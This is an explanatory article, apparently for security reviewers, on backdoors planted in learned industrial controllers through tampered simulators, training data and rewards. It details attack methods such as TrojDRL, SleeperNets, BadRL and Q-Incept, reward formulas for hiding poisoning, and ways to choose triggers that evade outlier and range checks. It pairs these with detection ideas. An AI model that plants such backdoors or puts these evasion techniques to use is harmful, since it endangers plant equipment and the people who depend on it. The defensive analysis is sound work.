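# Backdoored control policies: how they are planted through simulators and data, and how to check for them

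## What a backdoored controller is

A learned controller is a control program whose rule for turning measurements into commands comes from data or simulation. In a conventional controller, an engineer writes that rule by hand. Some chemical plants and data centres now run learned controllers. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a controller and that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a plant state, a sensor reading or a pattern over time. Without the trigger, the controller does its job well, so a buyer's acceptance test, which measures that performance, may not reveal the backdoor.

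Researchers have planted backdoors of this kind in game-playing programs, simulated robots and, more recently, two physical robots in a laboratory. Infrastructure differs from all of these, so judging the threat there largely means deciding which results still apply.

### A cooling-water loop

In a fictional factory's cooling-water loop, a pump drives water past hot equipment and on to a cooling tower. Once a minute, a controller reads five values (supply temperature, return temperature, flow, valve position and outdoor temperature) and sets the pump's speed.

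The five readings are an observation of the plant's state, which also includes many conditions that no sensor measures. Papers in this field often use "state" for both. The pump speed is the action, and the policy is the function that maps the readings to the action. The loop is closed because each command changes the flow and temperatures that the controller reads a minute later, with no operator in between.

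Training also needs a way to score behaviour. The reward is a number for each step, and for this pump it might be

r = −u³ − 0.5 × (degrees by which the return water exceeds 32 °C)

where u is pump speed as a fraction of full speed. The cube is there because a pump's power draw rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Suppose that at 60 percent speed the return water reaches 33 °C. The reward is −0.216 − 0.5 = −0.716. At 80 percent the water stays under the limit and the reward is −0.512, so the faster setting wins despite using more than twice the power. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted a little.

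Real reward functions look much like this one. The reward in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a constant minus four weighted terms: the cubes of the fan speeds, the valve openings, and one penalty each for two kinds of air temperature. Each penalty has the form ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)), which is close to zero when the temperature T is well below its limit ρ and grows almost linearly above it. The controller's state and action are larger than the fictional pump's. The state has around 80 values, and the action for a room with 11 cooling units has 22, a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit.

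### Three ways to train it

In reinforcement learning with a simulator, the training software tries pump speeds on a model of the loop and shifts the policy towards those that earn high rewards. No real equipment can overheat, and the software can simulate heat waves that the plant has never had. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a variant that starts each simulated run from a real historical observation, tries different actions, and keeps the state-action pairs with the best reward as training data for the policy.

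Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy without a simulator, using a fixed set of logged states, actions and rewards. These logs typically come from the plant's historian, the database of its past measurements and commands. Zhan and colleagues chose this approach because accurate simulators of a server room's heat flows are very hard to build. The logs cover a narrow range of behaviour because the old conventional controllers produced them. An offline algorithm can badly overrate actions that hardly appear in the logs, so most methods keep the policy close to the recorded data.

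Imitation learning uses records of what skilled operators did with the pump to fit a policy that would have done the same, and it needs no reward. Some newer models combine elements of both approaches based on logs. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn to reproduce logged actions but also take the desired future reward as an input.

The training method matters to a security reviewer because it determines what an attacker needs access to. The classic way to backdoor a policy that learns from rewards is to tamper with the rewards. But when Dai and colleagues tampered with rewards in the training data for models that learn by copying logs, it made almost no difference to whether the models learned the backdoor. The choice of trigger and target action mattered instead.

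### Learned controllers in service

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa, the team built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it. Operators then spent six months reviewing each recommendation and typing the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. In early 2022 the policy ran the valves by itself for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after a field test of almost a year, and by 2026 the controller had been in routine closed-loop use for more than four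 years. The companies say it uses about 40 percent less steam than manual control.

ENEOS Materials kept its alarms, interlocks and rule-based limits active throughout, and operators can switch the AI off. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35-day run, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it. That is sensible if the controller works, but it is also a security concern, because an odd command alone no longer prompts operators to call.

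Data-centre cooling is the other established use. Since 2021, Meta has let a policy directly set the supply airflow at a pilot region, where it reports 20 percent less fan energy and 4 percent less water. In 2024 it was extending the method to its other existing sites. Zhan and colleagues ran a policy for 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre and measured savings of 14 to 21 percent with no breach of the temperature limits. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) confirms that operators increasingly use AI for this, but warns that the published savings are not always comparable.

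AI is still rarely used for closed-loop control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists uses of AI across the layers of a plant. Most are advisory, such as spotting equipment faults or predicting when maintenance is needed. The closest to direct control are small pre-trained models inside local controllers, for tasks such as load balancing or holding a known safe state.

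### The two conditions

Suppose someone tampers with the fictional pump controller so that it stops the pump whenever one particular combination of readings occurs. To count as backdoored, the controller must take the target action when the trigger is present, and its clean performance, meaning its performance without the trigger, must match that of an honest controller.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, write both as quantities for the attacker to minimise. Let π be a policy from honest training and π⁺ the backdoored one. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, and a⁺ the target action. The target-action condition is

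minimise the average over states s of L(π⁺(δ(s)), a⁺)

where L measures how far the command falls from the target. The clean-performance condition is

minimise the average over states s of |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)|

where V is the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from state s onwards in the untampered task.

An older formulation asks for damage instead of a particular command. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning, write R(π, E) for the expected total reward of a policy in the normal environment E, and E⁺ for the same environment with the trigger in it. The attacker wants |R(π, E) − R(π⁺, E)| to stay below a small number and R(π, E) − R(π⁺, E⁺) to be as large as possible. They add a check that is easy to overlook:

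|R(π, E) − R(π, E⁺)| < ε

The honest policy must do about as well with the trigger as without it. If an honest pump controller also fails on the suspicious readings, the readings are hard to handle, and the failure is not evidence of tampering.

Only the attacker is well placed to check the clean-performance condition, because checking it requires comparing the backdoored policy with a clean one. Researchers train both, but a buyer receives a single controller. On a simulated running robot, Rathbun and colleagues' backdoored policies averaged a return (total reward) of 1,628, about 6 percent below the 1,736 for clean ones. Returns varied by roughly 100 from one training run to the next, so no acceptance test would flag the difference.

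Some attacks noticeably reduce a controller's normal performance. In a driving task with a small wheeled robot, the same researchers adapted an earlier attack, SleeperNets, which produced the target action 99.8 percent of the time but cut the average clean return by a third. Such a controller meets only one of the two conditions, and an ordinary performance test has a fair chance of detecting it.

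### What counts as a successful attack

If the pump had only three settings (off, half, full), a researcher could measure success by showing the controller many triggered states and recording how often it picks "off". Games have discrete actions like these, but a real pump's speed is continuous. A policy will almost never output exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide what is close enough. Rathbun and colleagues count a success when every component of the command is within 0.2 of the target. Their simulated robots take commands between −1 and 1, so the tolerance is a tenth of the full range. If pump speed were scaled the same way and the target were "stop", any speed from 0 to 10 percent would count as a success.

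Published success rates can therefore understate or overstate the danger of an attack. If the trigger slows a pump to 15 percent speed, the attack counts as a failure, even though the equipment downstream may overheat. In the server room, which has 22 outputs, a near-perfect attack counts as a miss if one fan is outside the tolerance. Test protocols also differ. Dai and colleagues insert the trigger at one step in each of 100 test runs and check whether that single command hit the target, but in a slow thermal loop one bad minute might have no effect. A more informative measure for process plant is the number of consecutive steps for which the trigger must stay present before something irreversible happens. Kiourti and colleagues used this measure in games.

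Some target actions are also easier to plant than others. In Dai and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot, one implanting method succeeded every time when the target was an end of the command range, but 11 percent of the time when it was the midpoint. "Stop the pump" and "run it at full speed" are probably easier to plant than "hold 50 percent", and they also tend to be more dangerous.

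All these figures are for what researchers call action-level backdoors, which force a specific command. A policy-level backdoor makes the controller issue whatever commands produce a broader result, such as the lowest possible reward while the trigger is present, so a success rate based on a target action would miss it.

### Two attacks that are not backdoors

An intruder who makes the supply-temperature sensor read five degrees low can cause even a controller with no backdoor to slow the pump when it should not. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks that alter a trained model's inputs as evasion. Because the policy itself is sound, replacing the controller would not help. The remedy is to protect the sensors and cross-check their readings.

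Poisoning can also make a controller worse without planting a backdoor. An attacker might corrupt enough of the training data that the pump controller always wastes energy or lets the temperature swing. NIST classes this as an attack on availability. It can be expensive, but a competent acceptance test should find it because the faults show in normal operation.

A backdoor combines both, since the attacker tampers with training and then exploits the result at run time. In plant controllers, a backdoor doesn't always require control of run-time data, although NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and run-time data. Someone must alter the readings to produce an active trigger, which lies outside the plant's normal states, but a passive trigger is a state the plant can reach by itself.

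### Who could plant one

Papers on backdoor attacks differ mainly in how much access they give the attacker. Kiourti and colleagues describe a strong attacker, for example a firm that trains the policy under contract, who can change states, actions and rewards at every training step. Their weak attacker supplies only the training environment and can change states and rewards but not the policy's actions. Later work distinguishes attackers who can change rewards from those who can only read them, because an attacker who only reads rewards can still learn which actions earn more reward.

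Attacks also differ in timing. An inner-loop attacker alters data during each training step and can't see what happens next. An outer-loop attacker alters the data after it is stored and can study whole runs, but often needs malware with direct access to the training machine's memory. Dai and colleagues instead edit the finished model, without the original training data.

Access to the rewards gives an attacker only a small advantage. SleeperNets, an outer-loop attack that reads and writes rewards, had a 100 percent success rate in each of four Atari games. Daze, Rathbun and colleagues' own attack, works from inside the simulator without access to rewards and succeeded between 97.6 and 99.9 percent of the time. Both attacks put the trigger in 0.3 percent of training steps. Securing the reward code without examining the simulator therefore offers little protection.

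In a project like the pump controller, access would typically fall out as follows.

| Kind of access | Who usually holds it | Attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Change observations and transitions (how the simulated plant responds) at each training step | Developer of the simulator or digital twin; firm that runs the training | Daze, by Rathbun and colleagues |
| Read or write rewards | Author of the reward code; firm that runs the training; cloud host | Weak attacker in Kiourti and colleagues |
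| Overwrite the policy's actions during training | Firm that runs the training; cloud host | Strong attacker in Kiourti and colleagues |
| Alter data after storage | Historian administrators and data contractors for plant logs; cloud host for training records | SleeperNets |
| Edit the finished model | Vendor; integrator; anyone who can overwrite the model file | TrojanTO, by Dai and colleagues |
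| Falsify live readings (for active triggers) | Instrument technicians; remote-maintenance firms; network intruders | Run-time half of most published attacks |

NIST adds control of source code, including the open-source libraries that training software depends on. Whoever maintains those libraries could have several of the kinds of access listed in the table.

One firm often holds several of these for ordinary business reasons. At Yokkaichi, the plant's staff sent operating data to Yokogawa online, and Yokogawa used their analyses to revise the model after a maintenance shutdown. Nothing suggests that anyone misused this arrangement, and the project probably could not have worked without it. Meta, by contrast, describes the simulator, the sensor data and the policy as its own, so a backdoor there would more likely come from insiders or borrowed software.

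### Has it happened?

As of early December 2026, no case of a planted backdoor in a learned controller at a working plant is publicly known. This is weak evidence of safety, because few learned controllers run plants in closed loop, and the owner of one with a well-made backdoor would have nothing to report until the trigger occurred.

It would also be wrong to assume that many backdoored controllers have gone undetected, because attackers probably have easier options. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) covers a joint warning from the NSA, CISA and other agencies about real attacks on programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run conventional plant logic. The attackers used AI as a tool and didn't need to plant anything in a learned policy.

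Backdoored controllers have so far been confined to laboratory work, which is moving towards real machines. Yang (2026), in *Silent Sabotage*, planted backdoors in robot controllers built on large language models, but only in simulation. The trigger was a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions. Rathbun and colleagues loaded policies trained in a tampered simulator onto two physical robots. When the trigger was in view, one robot accelerated into a vehicle that it otherwise avoided, and the other swerved, crashed and dropped the ball it was delivering.

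## What can serve as a trigger in a plant

In games, the usual trigger is a small patch of pixels. Kiourti and colleagues used a 3×3 square in a corner of an Atari screen. Nothing in the game depends on those nine pixels, so an attacker can recolour them without moving the ball or changing the score.

Plant readings are physically related, so changing one can make it inconsistent with others. In the fictional cooling loop, suppose water reaches the equipment at 25 °C and leaves it at 31 °C, at 100 litres a second. These readings imply a heat load of 100 × 4.19 × 6, or about 2,500 kW. If an intruder changes the supply reading to 30 °C, the implied load drops to about 420 kW, while the equipment's electricity meter still shows full power. The flow reading similarly has to be consistent with pump speed and valve position.

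An attacker can still falsify a reading and hope that nobody compares it with the others. Or the attacker can use a state the plant can actually reach as the trigger, so that the readings are physically consistent.

### Active and passive triggers

*Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2024) introduced the distinction between active triggers, which need a falsified reading, and passive triggers, which the system can reach by itself. The paper's example of an active trigger is an odd value for a self-driving car's vertical acceleration, which may go unnoticed because vertical acceleration matters so little for driving. In the passive example, a robot arm rams a wall whenever its distance sensor shows that the wall is near.

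An active trigger lets the attacker choose when to activate the backdoor, but it requires access to live readings, perhaps years after training. A passive trigger needs no such access, but the attacker loses control of the timing unless they can steer the plant into the triggering state. Jiang and colleagues consider passive triggers more harmful because they leave less time to react. Passive triggers are also worrying because an intruder can fake one by falsifying several readings consistently, and cross-checking the readings would reveal nothing wrong.

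The controllers in this work learn from formal safety rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements must behave over time. One such rule could be "the return water always stays below 32 °C". Software calculates the margin by which a run satisfies each rule, called the robustness, and training uses it as the reward. For an "always" rule, the robustness is the smallest margin during the run. If the return water peaks at 31.2 °C, the robustness is 0.8, and if it peaks at 33 °C, the robustness is −1.

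The attacker in this threat model can see all the sensor data and the safety rules, and can alter readings and rewards during training. They don't know the learning algorithm and can't change its parameters. A strong attacker can also overwrite actions. Jiang and colleagues suggest an untrustworthy third-party simulator as a practical way to gain this access.

For a passive trigger, the attacker penalises the policy for entering the trigger zone, so that it doesn't head there from a distance. Inside the zone, the reward favours missing the goal and breaking the safety rule, with a bonus for an actual violation. The written rule can stay correct because the attacker changes only the reward computed from it during training.

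The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a small robot must do a job without touching hazards or walls. The active trigger was an acceleration reading of 5, and the passive trigger was the robot coming within 0.3 distance units of an unsafe region. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke the safety rule when the attacker could poison 2 percent of training steps.

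| Task | Passive, strong attacker | Passive, weak attacker | Active, strong attacker | Active, weak attacker | Active-trigger policies with no trigger present (strong / weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 51 | 41 | 60 | 51 | 13 / 11 |
| Drive in a circle | 37 | 29 | 50 | 41 | 11 / 12 |
| Push a box | 99 | 83 | 98 | 48 | 27 / 24 |
| Press a button | 90 | 89 | 90 | 77 | 30 / 20 |

Few plant owners would accept the rates in the last column. The tables give no matching figure for an unpoisoned policy. Most of these violations probably reflect how hard the tasks are, because raising the poisoning rate from 0.5 to 2 percent in the strong active attack added only about three points on three of the four tasks. An adapted version of Kiourti and colleagues' attack did much worse. On the box task, its policy broke the rule in 92 percent of runs with the trigger and 84 percent without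 it, so the attack had mostly just produced a bad controller.

Outside the trigger zone, the policies with passive triggers performed their tasks about as well as policies without a backdoor. But a passive trigger needs no manipulation, so a buyer running an ordinary test would see violations at roughly the reported rate, 29 to 99 percent of runs. To pass acceptance testing in a plant, a passive trigger would have to be a much rarer condition than "close to the limit".

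### Combinations of ordinary values

A trigger can be a rare combination of ordinary values. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) backdoored the controller of a self-driving car on a simulated 230-metre ring road. The car was meant to smooth out the traffic jams that human drivers create. The trigger combined the car's own speed (about 4.0 m/s), the speed of the car in front (about 2.0 m/s) and the gap between them (about 2.4 m). In that state a normal controller brakes, but the backdoored one accelerated.

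The attacker drives the car in front and only has to slow down to trigger the backdoor. When triggered, the backdoored car crashed in all 20 simulations, each with a different starting arrangement. Without the trigger, its average total reward was 468.2, against 469.2 for the controller without a backdoor. Another trigger, with a gap of about 12 m, made the car brake sharply and brought back the traffic jams.

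Wang and colleagues chose trigger values that would pass an outlier test. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a data set, accounting for the spread of each variable and the correlations between them. The cut-off was 26.98, which contained 99 percent of genuine data. The crash trigger scored 8.8 and the congestion trigger 15.48. Two published methods for finding poisoned samples also failed to separate the triggers from genuine data.

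The crash trigger also sustains itself, because once the car accelerates, the gap can only shrink and the condition holds until impact. A pump could have the same problem if low flow makes the controller slow the pump, since the flow then falls further and the trigger stays on. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a trigger is harmless just because the attacker can produce it only briefly.

### Triggers from the training distribution

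Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call a trigger in-distribution if the environment can produce it on its own, and simple if it cannot. They tested in-distribution triggers in a grid game where the player must cross a river of lava. Three extra lava squares are a normal part of the game, but when they form a cross or T with the river, the backdoored player walks into the lava. It reached the goal in 97 of 100 runs without the pattern and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 runs with it. The trigger was active in all ten copies of the game used in training, so an inspector would have had far more poisoned steps to find than in the attack by Rathbun and colleagues, which needed to poison 0.3 percent of steps.

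*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) adds that the trigger must be extremely rare in natural operation and that the attacker must be able to cause it deliberately. But the paper's own trigger in the Atari game Breakout, a missing tile in the wall, looks ordinary and can't occur in practice under the game's rules. So "in-distribution" can mean that a state is possible or only that it resembles normal data. In a plant, readings that are each within their usual range but together violate the heat balance only resemble normal data.

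The difference affects which defence works. Vyas and colleagues tried a published filter that removes from each image whatever doesn't fit the main patterns in clean images. It removed a white square in the corner but left the missing tile. A check that knew the rules of Breakout could have caught the missing tile, and a heat-balance check could do the same in the cooling loop. Neither check would catch a trigger that is a state the plant can really reach.

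### Patterns over time

All the triggers so far can appear in a single set of readings. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) calls these instant triggers and calls patterns that span several steps sequential triggers. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a sequential trigger for a simulated scheduler that assigns 1,000 computing jobs to ten virtual machines. The trigger is a set of inequalities between successive values. One sequence that sets it off is 0.42, 0.47, 0.05 and 0.17 (scaled values), which rises slightly, drops sharply and then recovers slightly. A range check on single values would pass all four. The attack worked 97.5 percent of the time, with 97.8 percent accuracy on clean data.

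An ordinary customer could send this trigger as a series of job requests, and the scheduler has no influence over what customers send. Heat load and outdoor temperature are similar inputs in the cooling loop, since the pump controller responds to them but doesn't set them. An oscillation at a chosen frequency could also serve as a trigger pattern, and it matters most for conventional loops tuned from data.

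A reviewer should ask whether the policy has memory. Yu and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and kept both the trigger and its effect to ten steps or fewer because such memory fades. A policy without memory that receives only the current readings can't compare them with earlier ones. But *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) points out that a policy needs no record of the past if the current state shows that the trigger has occurred. A tank level or a running average among the inputs could show this, because both depend on earlier conditions.

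The trigger may also disappear long before the controller misbehaves. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), the trigger appears at one random step, and from then on training rewards the policy for pursuing the attacker's goal. Anyone investigating an odd command from a policy with memory would need the readings from well before the command.

### Which reading carries the trigger

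In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose which reading to falsify by estimating how much each input influences the policy's output and picking the most influential one. They then search for the value of that input that best produces the target action. On nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to running, their triggers worked 87 to 100 percent of the time with PPO, a common training algorithm. Without the trigger, the policies scored 79 to 100 on a scale where 100 is the best score observed for the task. With A2C, an older algorithm, the triggers worked 54 to 74 percent of the time.

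Li and colleagues compare triggers using a score that combines success rate and clean performance, with a maximum of 1. On four of the tasks, the optimised trigger scored between 0.97 and 1.00. Assigning a random value to the chosen reading lowered the score to between 0.16 and 0.29, and picking the reading at random could lower it below 0.2. Falsifying every reading at once was no better than falsifying the best one.

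A defender can compute the same ranking for a delivered controller and protect the most influential sensors first, but the other sensors can also carry triggers. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports near-100 percent success in 12 Atari games with triggers in less sensitive parts of the input, and the acceleration reading in Jiang and colleagues' car example also had little influence. Either kind of reading could well work as a trigger, because changing an influential one easily moves the output, and one that the clean policy ignores can take on a new meaning without harming clean performance.

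### Is the trigger realistic?

A reviewer who has found a candidate trigger, through a search or an incident, should first ask who could cause it. Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*, argue that altering a victim's observations at will may be impractical, and that an outsider can more realistically influence those observations through actions. For the pump, the reviewer should therefore list who can change each reading, how far and how fast. A production planner can change the heat load within minutes, and someone with a heat gun can warm an outdoor sensor without any change in the weather.

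Other sensors may contradict a false temperature reading. Suppose the flow meter has a standard error of 2 percent and each temperature sensor has one of 0.1 °C. If the supply and return temperatures differ by 6 °C, the calculated heat load is uncertain by about 3 percent. An alarm set at three times that uncertainty would miss a false offset of up to about half a degree. A much larger offset should raise the alarm, provided that the plant also measures the load independently and the intruder can't falsify that measurement too. Power grids allow stricter checks because their readings must satisfy the power-flow equations, although an attacker can design triggers that satisfy them too.

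Noise and filtering make small or brief triggers less effective. A five-minute moving average turns a one-minute spike of 5 °C into a bump of 1 °C, so the attacker would have to hold the false reading for longer. This protection is weaker if the training simulator included the same filter, because the backdoor would then respond to the filtered signal.

There is little direct evidence on how sensor noise affects a trigger. Li and colleagues' combined score fell from at least 0.97 to about 0.85 under moderate noise, and to around 0.2 or less on several tasks under heavy noise. But they added the noise while searching for the trigger value, so the drop shows the effect of choosing a poor value and is only weak evidence of what a noisy sensor would do in service.

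Sensor noise can stop a trigger from firing even when the attacker controls the true values being measured. Suppose the trigger requires three readings to fall inside narrow bands, and the attacker brings each true value to the centre of its band. If each band extends one standard deviation of sensor noise either side of its centre, and the noise is independent and normally distributed, all three readings land inside in only 32 percent of samples. Doubling the width of the bands raises this to 87 percent, but also makes the trigger more likely to occur by accident.

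### How often would it occur by accident?

Suppose each of the three readings spends 1 percent of its time inside its band. If the readings are independent, all three are inside their bands at once in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of samples, or one in a million. One sample a minute is 525,600 samples a year, so the backdoor would activate about once every two years. If each reading spent 2 percent of its time inside its band, the backdoor would activate eight times as often, or about once every three months.

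Plant readings are seldom independent. On a hot afternoon, for instance, the outdoor, supply and return temperatures all rise together. The general formula is

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

where A, B and C are the events that each reading is inside its band. The table keeps P(A) at 1 percent and changes the other two terms.

| Relation between the readings | P(B given A) and P(C given A and B) | Share of samples | Average at one sample a minute |
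|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% each | 1 in 1,000,000 | once in 1.9 years |
| Moderately linked | 10% each | 1 in 10,000 | once a week |
| Closely linked | 50% each | 1 in 400 | 3.6 times a day |
| Always in their bands together | 100% each | 1 in 100 | 14 times a day |
| Physically incompatible | P(C given A and B) is zero | none | never |

Multiplying the three percentages can therefore underestimate accidental activation by a factor of thousands. It can also overestimate it when the combination goes against the usual correlation. A cold day with a heavy heat load, for example, happens less often than the separate percentages suggest. Such states suit an attacker because they are rare but possible, and somebody who controls production could create one on a chosen day. If physics rules out the combination, only false readings can produce it, so the trigger is an active one.

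Readings also change slowly, so samples that match the trigger tend to come in runs. If each visit to the trigger state lasts 30 minutes, a one-in-a-million trigger produces one visit every 57 years on average, instead of a single minute every two years. The longer visit is worse for a slow thermal loop, which could tolerate one minute of bad control but perhaps not 30.

These rates limit what a trial can reveal. A 35-day run, like the one at the ENEOS plant, would contain 50,400 samples at one a minute. If the samples were independent, the run would have an over 99 percent chance of including a trigger that occurs in one sample in 10,000, but only a 5 percent chance if the trigger occurs in one in a million. Plant conditions change slowly, so successive samples are correlated and both chances are lower.

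For a specific candidate, counting matching samples in the historian is better than multiplying percentages. A state that never appears in n independent samples may still occur, with a 95 percent upper limit on its frequency of about 3/n. For two years of one-minute data, that limit is one in 350,000 samples, or about once every eight months. Slow changes weaken the limit further because they make successive samples less independent.

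Attackers can also use training to make accidental activation less likely. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, Chen et al. used the movements of other vehicles as triggers for five driving policies. They included movements in the training data that resembled the trigger but were not supposed to activate the backdoor. A controller trained this way should misbehave less often by chance, and a search that tries states close to the trigger could easily miss the backdoor.

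## Reviewing the reward code

A trigger has no effect until training links it to the target action. Most published attacks create that link by changing the reward in the few training steps where the trigger appears. Rewards are also easier to review than most things, because each is a single number and there is usually a written rule for calculating it.

### What an action is worth

Training compares actions by their Q-values. An action's Q-value is the reward it earns now plus everything the policy can expect to earn afterwards:

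Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, V is the expected total discounted reward as before, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1.

Adding 1 to the fictional cooling pump's reward at every step makes the totals positive. While the return water stays below 32 °C, the reward is then 1 − u³, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose in one state the controller must choose between half speed and off. Switching off saves power immediately, but the water then overheats before the pump can restart.

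| Action | Reward now | Discounted rewards later | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 0.875 | 9.125 | 10 |
| Off | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without tampering, the controller learns to choose half speed, which is worth 10 in this state, over "off", which is worth 4. An attacker who wants "off" might add a fixed bonus of 5 whenever the trigger is present and the controller switches the pump off. That raises "off" to only 9, so the attack fails in this state. A bonus that is always 0.5 more than the gap between the two values works in every state. The gap here is 6, so the bonus is 6.5 and "off" rises to 10.5. In a state where the gap is only 0.4, the bonus would be 0.9.

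Very few altered steps are enough because the policy learns almost everything about triggered observations from those steps. Millions of clean steps contain no direct evidence that "off" is a bad choice when the trigger is present.

### Fixed bonuses

TrojDRL, the 2019 attack by Kiourti and colleagues, sets the reward in a triggered step to +1 if the policy takes the target action and to −1 if it takes any other. The −1 is necessary because training strengthens an action according to its advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average value of the state. If every triggered step received +1, the policy would learn that triggered states are good whatever it does, and the target action would gain no advantage. The strong attacker therefore forces the target action in half of the triggered steps and some other action in the rest. The weak attacker has to wait for the policy to try the target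 action on its own.

The targeted attacks needed to poison as few as 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025 percent. Across six Atari games, the backdoored policies took the target action 99 to 100 percent of the time when the trigger was present. In Breakout, the strong attacker's policy lost a life after an average of 24 consecutive frames with the trigger and the weak attacker's after 26, compared with 723 for an honest policy.

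TrojDRL would fail in the pump example because "off" would be worth 1 + 3 = 4, while half speed would be worth −1 + 9.125 = 8.125. It probably worked well in Atari games because one wrong move there rarely does much harm.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, poisoned only the states where the target action does the most harm, measured by the gap between the best action's Q-value and the target action's. The attacker needs a simulator of the untampered task to estimate this gap. The attack changes the reward by only the smallest positive reward that the task normally gives, and it tunes the trigger pattern to each observation. Poisoning 0.002 to 0.003 percent of steps gave a 100 percent success rate in four Atari games, with clean performance at 94 to 100 percent of normal. With the same number of poisoned steps, TrojDRL reached 99 percent in Pong but only 16 to 35 percent in the other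 three games.

It seems odd that this works, because a small fixed bonus is least likely to be enough in the states with the largest gaps. Later tests suggest that much of the effect comes from the tuned triggers.

### Rewards that track the future

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that for any fixed bonus and any poisoning rate, there is a task in which the attack fails. In one such task, the target action gives up a long stream of later rewards, and the bonus cannot make up for them once the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5.

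In another, the attack succeeds but hurts clean performance. The policy can finish by a fast or a slow route, and it learns to take the slow one because the extra steps give a trigger more chances to appear and add a bonus. This happens only if γ is greater than 1 minus the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, γ would have to exceed 0.995, so a reviewer can't count on this side effect to expose a sparse attack.

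SleeperNets avoids both problems by waiting until a training run has finished. It then works out what followed each step it wants to poison, and replaces the reward with

1 − γV(s′) for the target action, or −γV(s′) for any other action.

The later rewards cancel out when training adds them back in. In the pump example, the stored reward for "off" becomes 1 − 3 = −2 and the one for half speed becomes −9.125. Their Q-values are then 1 and 0, so "off" has the higher value regardless of what happens next. The attack also adjusts the reward one step earlier, so that the states leading up to the trigger keep their normal value. A reviewer looking for suspicious bonuses could miss the attack, because even the target action's stored reward is negative.

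With these rewards, the best possible policy always takes the target action when triggered and is also optimal in the untampered task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally, so it doesn't cover passive triggers. The attack can still work in practice with passive triggers if the triggered states are rare enough.

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on two Atari games, car racing, highway merging, a simulated robot car and Bitcoin trading. It succeeded 100 percent of the time in all six, and when the trigger was absent, the policies earned at least 96.5 percent of the normal return. The weak form of TrojDRL had success rates between 57 and 99.8 percent, and in car racing it cut the return without the trigger to 27 percent of normal. BadRL without its tuned triggers succeeded 99 percent of the time in Breakout, but 47 percent in Q\*bert and 0.2 percent in highway merging.

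SleeperNets doesn't need to control actions, and it stops poisoning whenever its success rate reaches 100 percent. In the trading task, it altered only 0.0006 percent of steps.

### Staying within the normal range

The size of SleeperNets' rewards can give the attack away. Normal pump rewards lie between 0 and 1 as long as the water stays cool, so a stored reward of −9.125 is easy to spot. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes a simple detector that flags any reward outside the range the task can produce. In Q\*bert, where normal rewards run from 0 to 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values from −5 to +6. Many training programs also clip or rescale rewards, which can erase the attacker's changes without anyone noticing them.

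If the pump's rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker can at most give "off" a reward of 1 and half speed a reward of 0. The Q-value is then 4 for "off" and 9.125 for half speed, so the attack fails.

The same paper introduces an attack, Q-Incept, that avoids the limit by changing the recorded actions. After a run has finished, it searches for steps where the controller's action turned out well, adds the trigger to the stored observation, and replaces the stored action with the target action. For the pump, the record would show that the controller chose "off" and then earned the 9.125 that half speed had actually earned. With a reward of 1 for the step itself, "off" appears to be worth 10.125, compared with at most 9.125 for half speed, and every reward is within the normal range.

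Q-Incept finds suitable steps by training its own estimate of the Q-values while the victim trains. It must be able to alter stored observations, actions and rewards. The table shows attack success rates when all three attacks had to keep rewards within the normal range.

| Task | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
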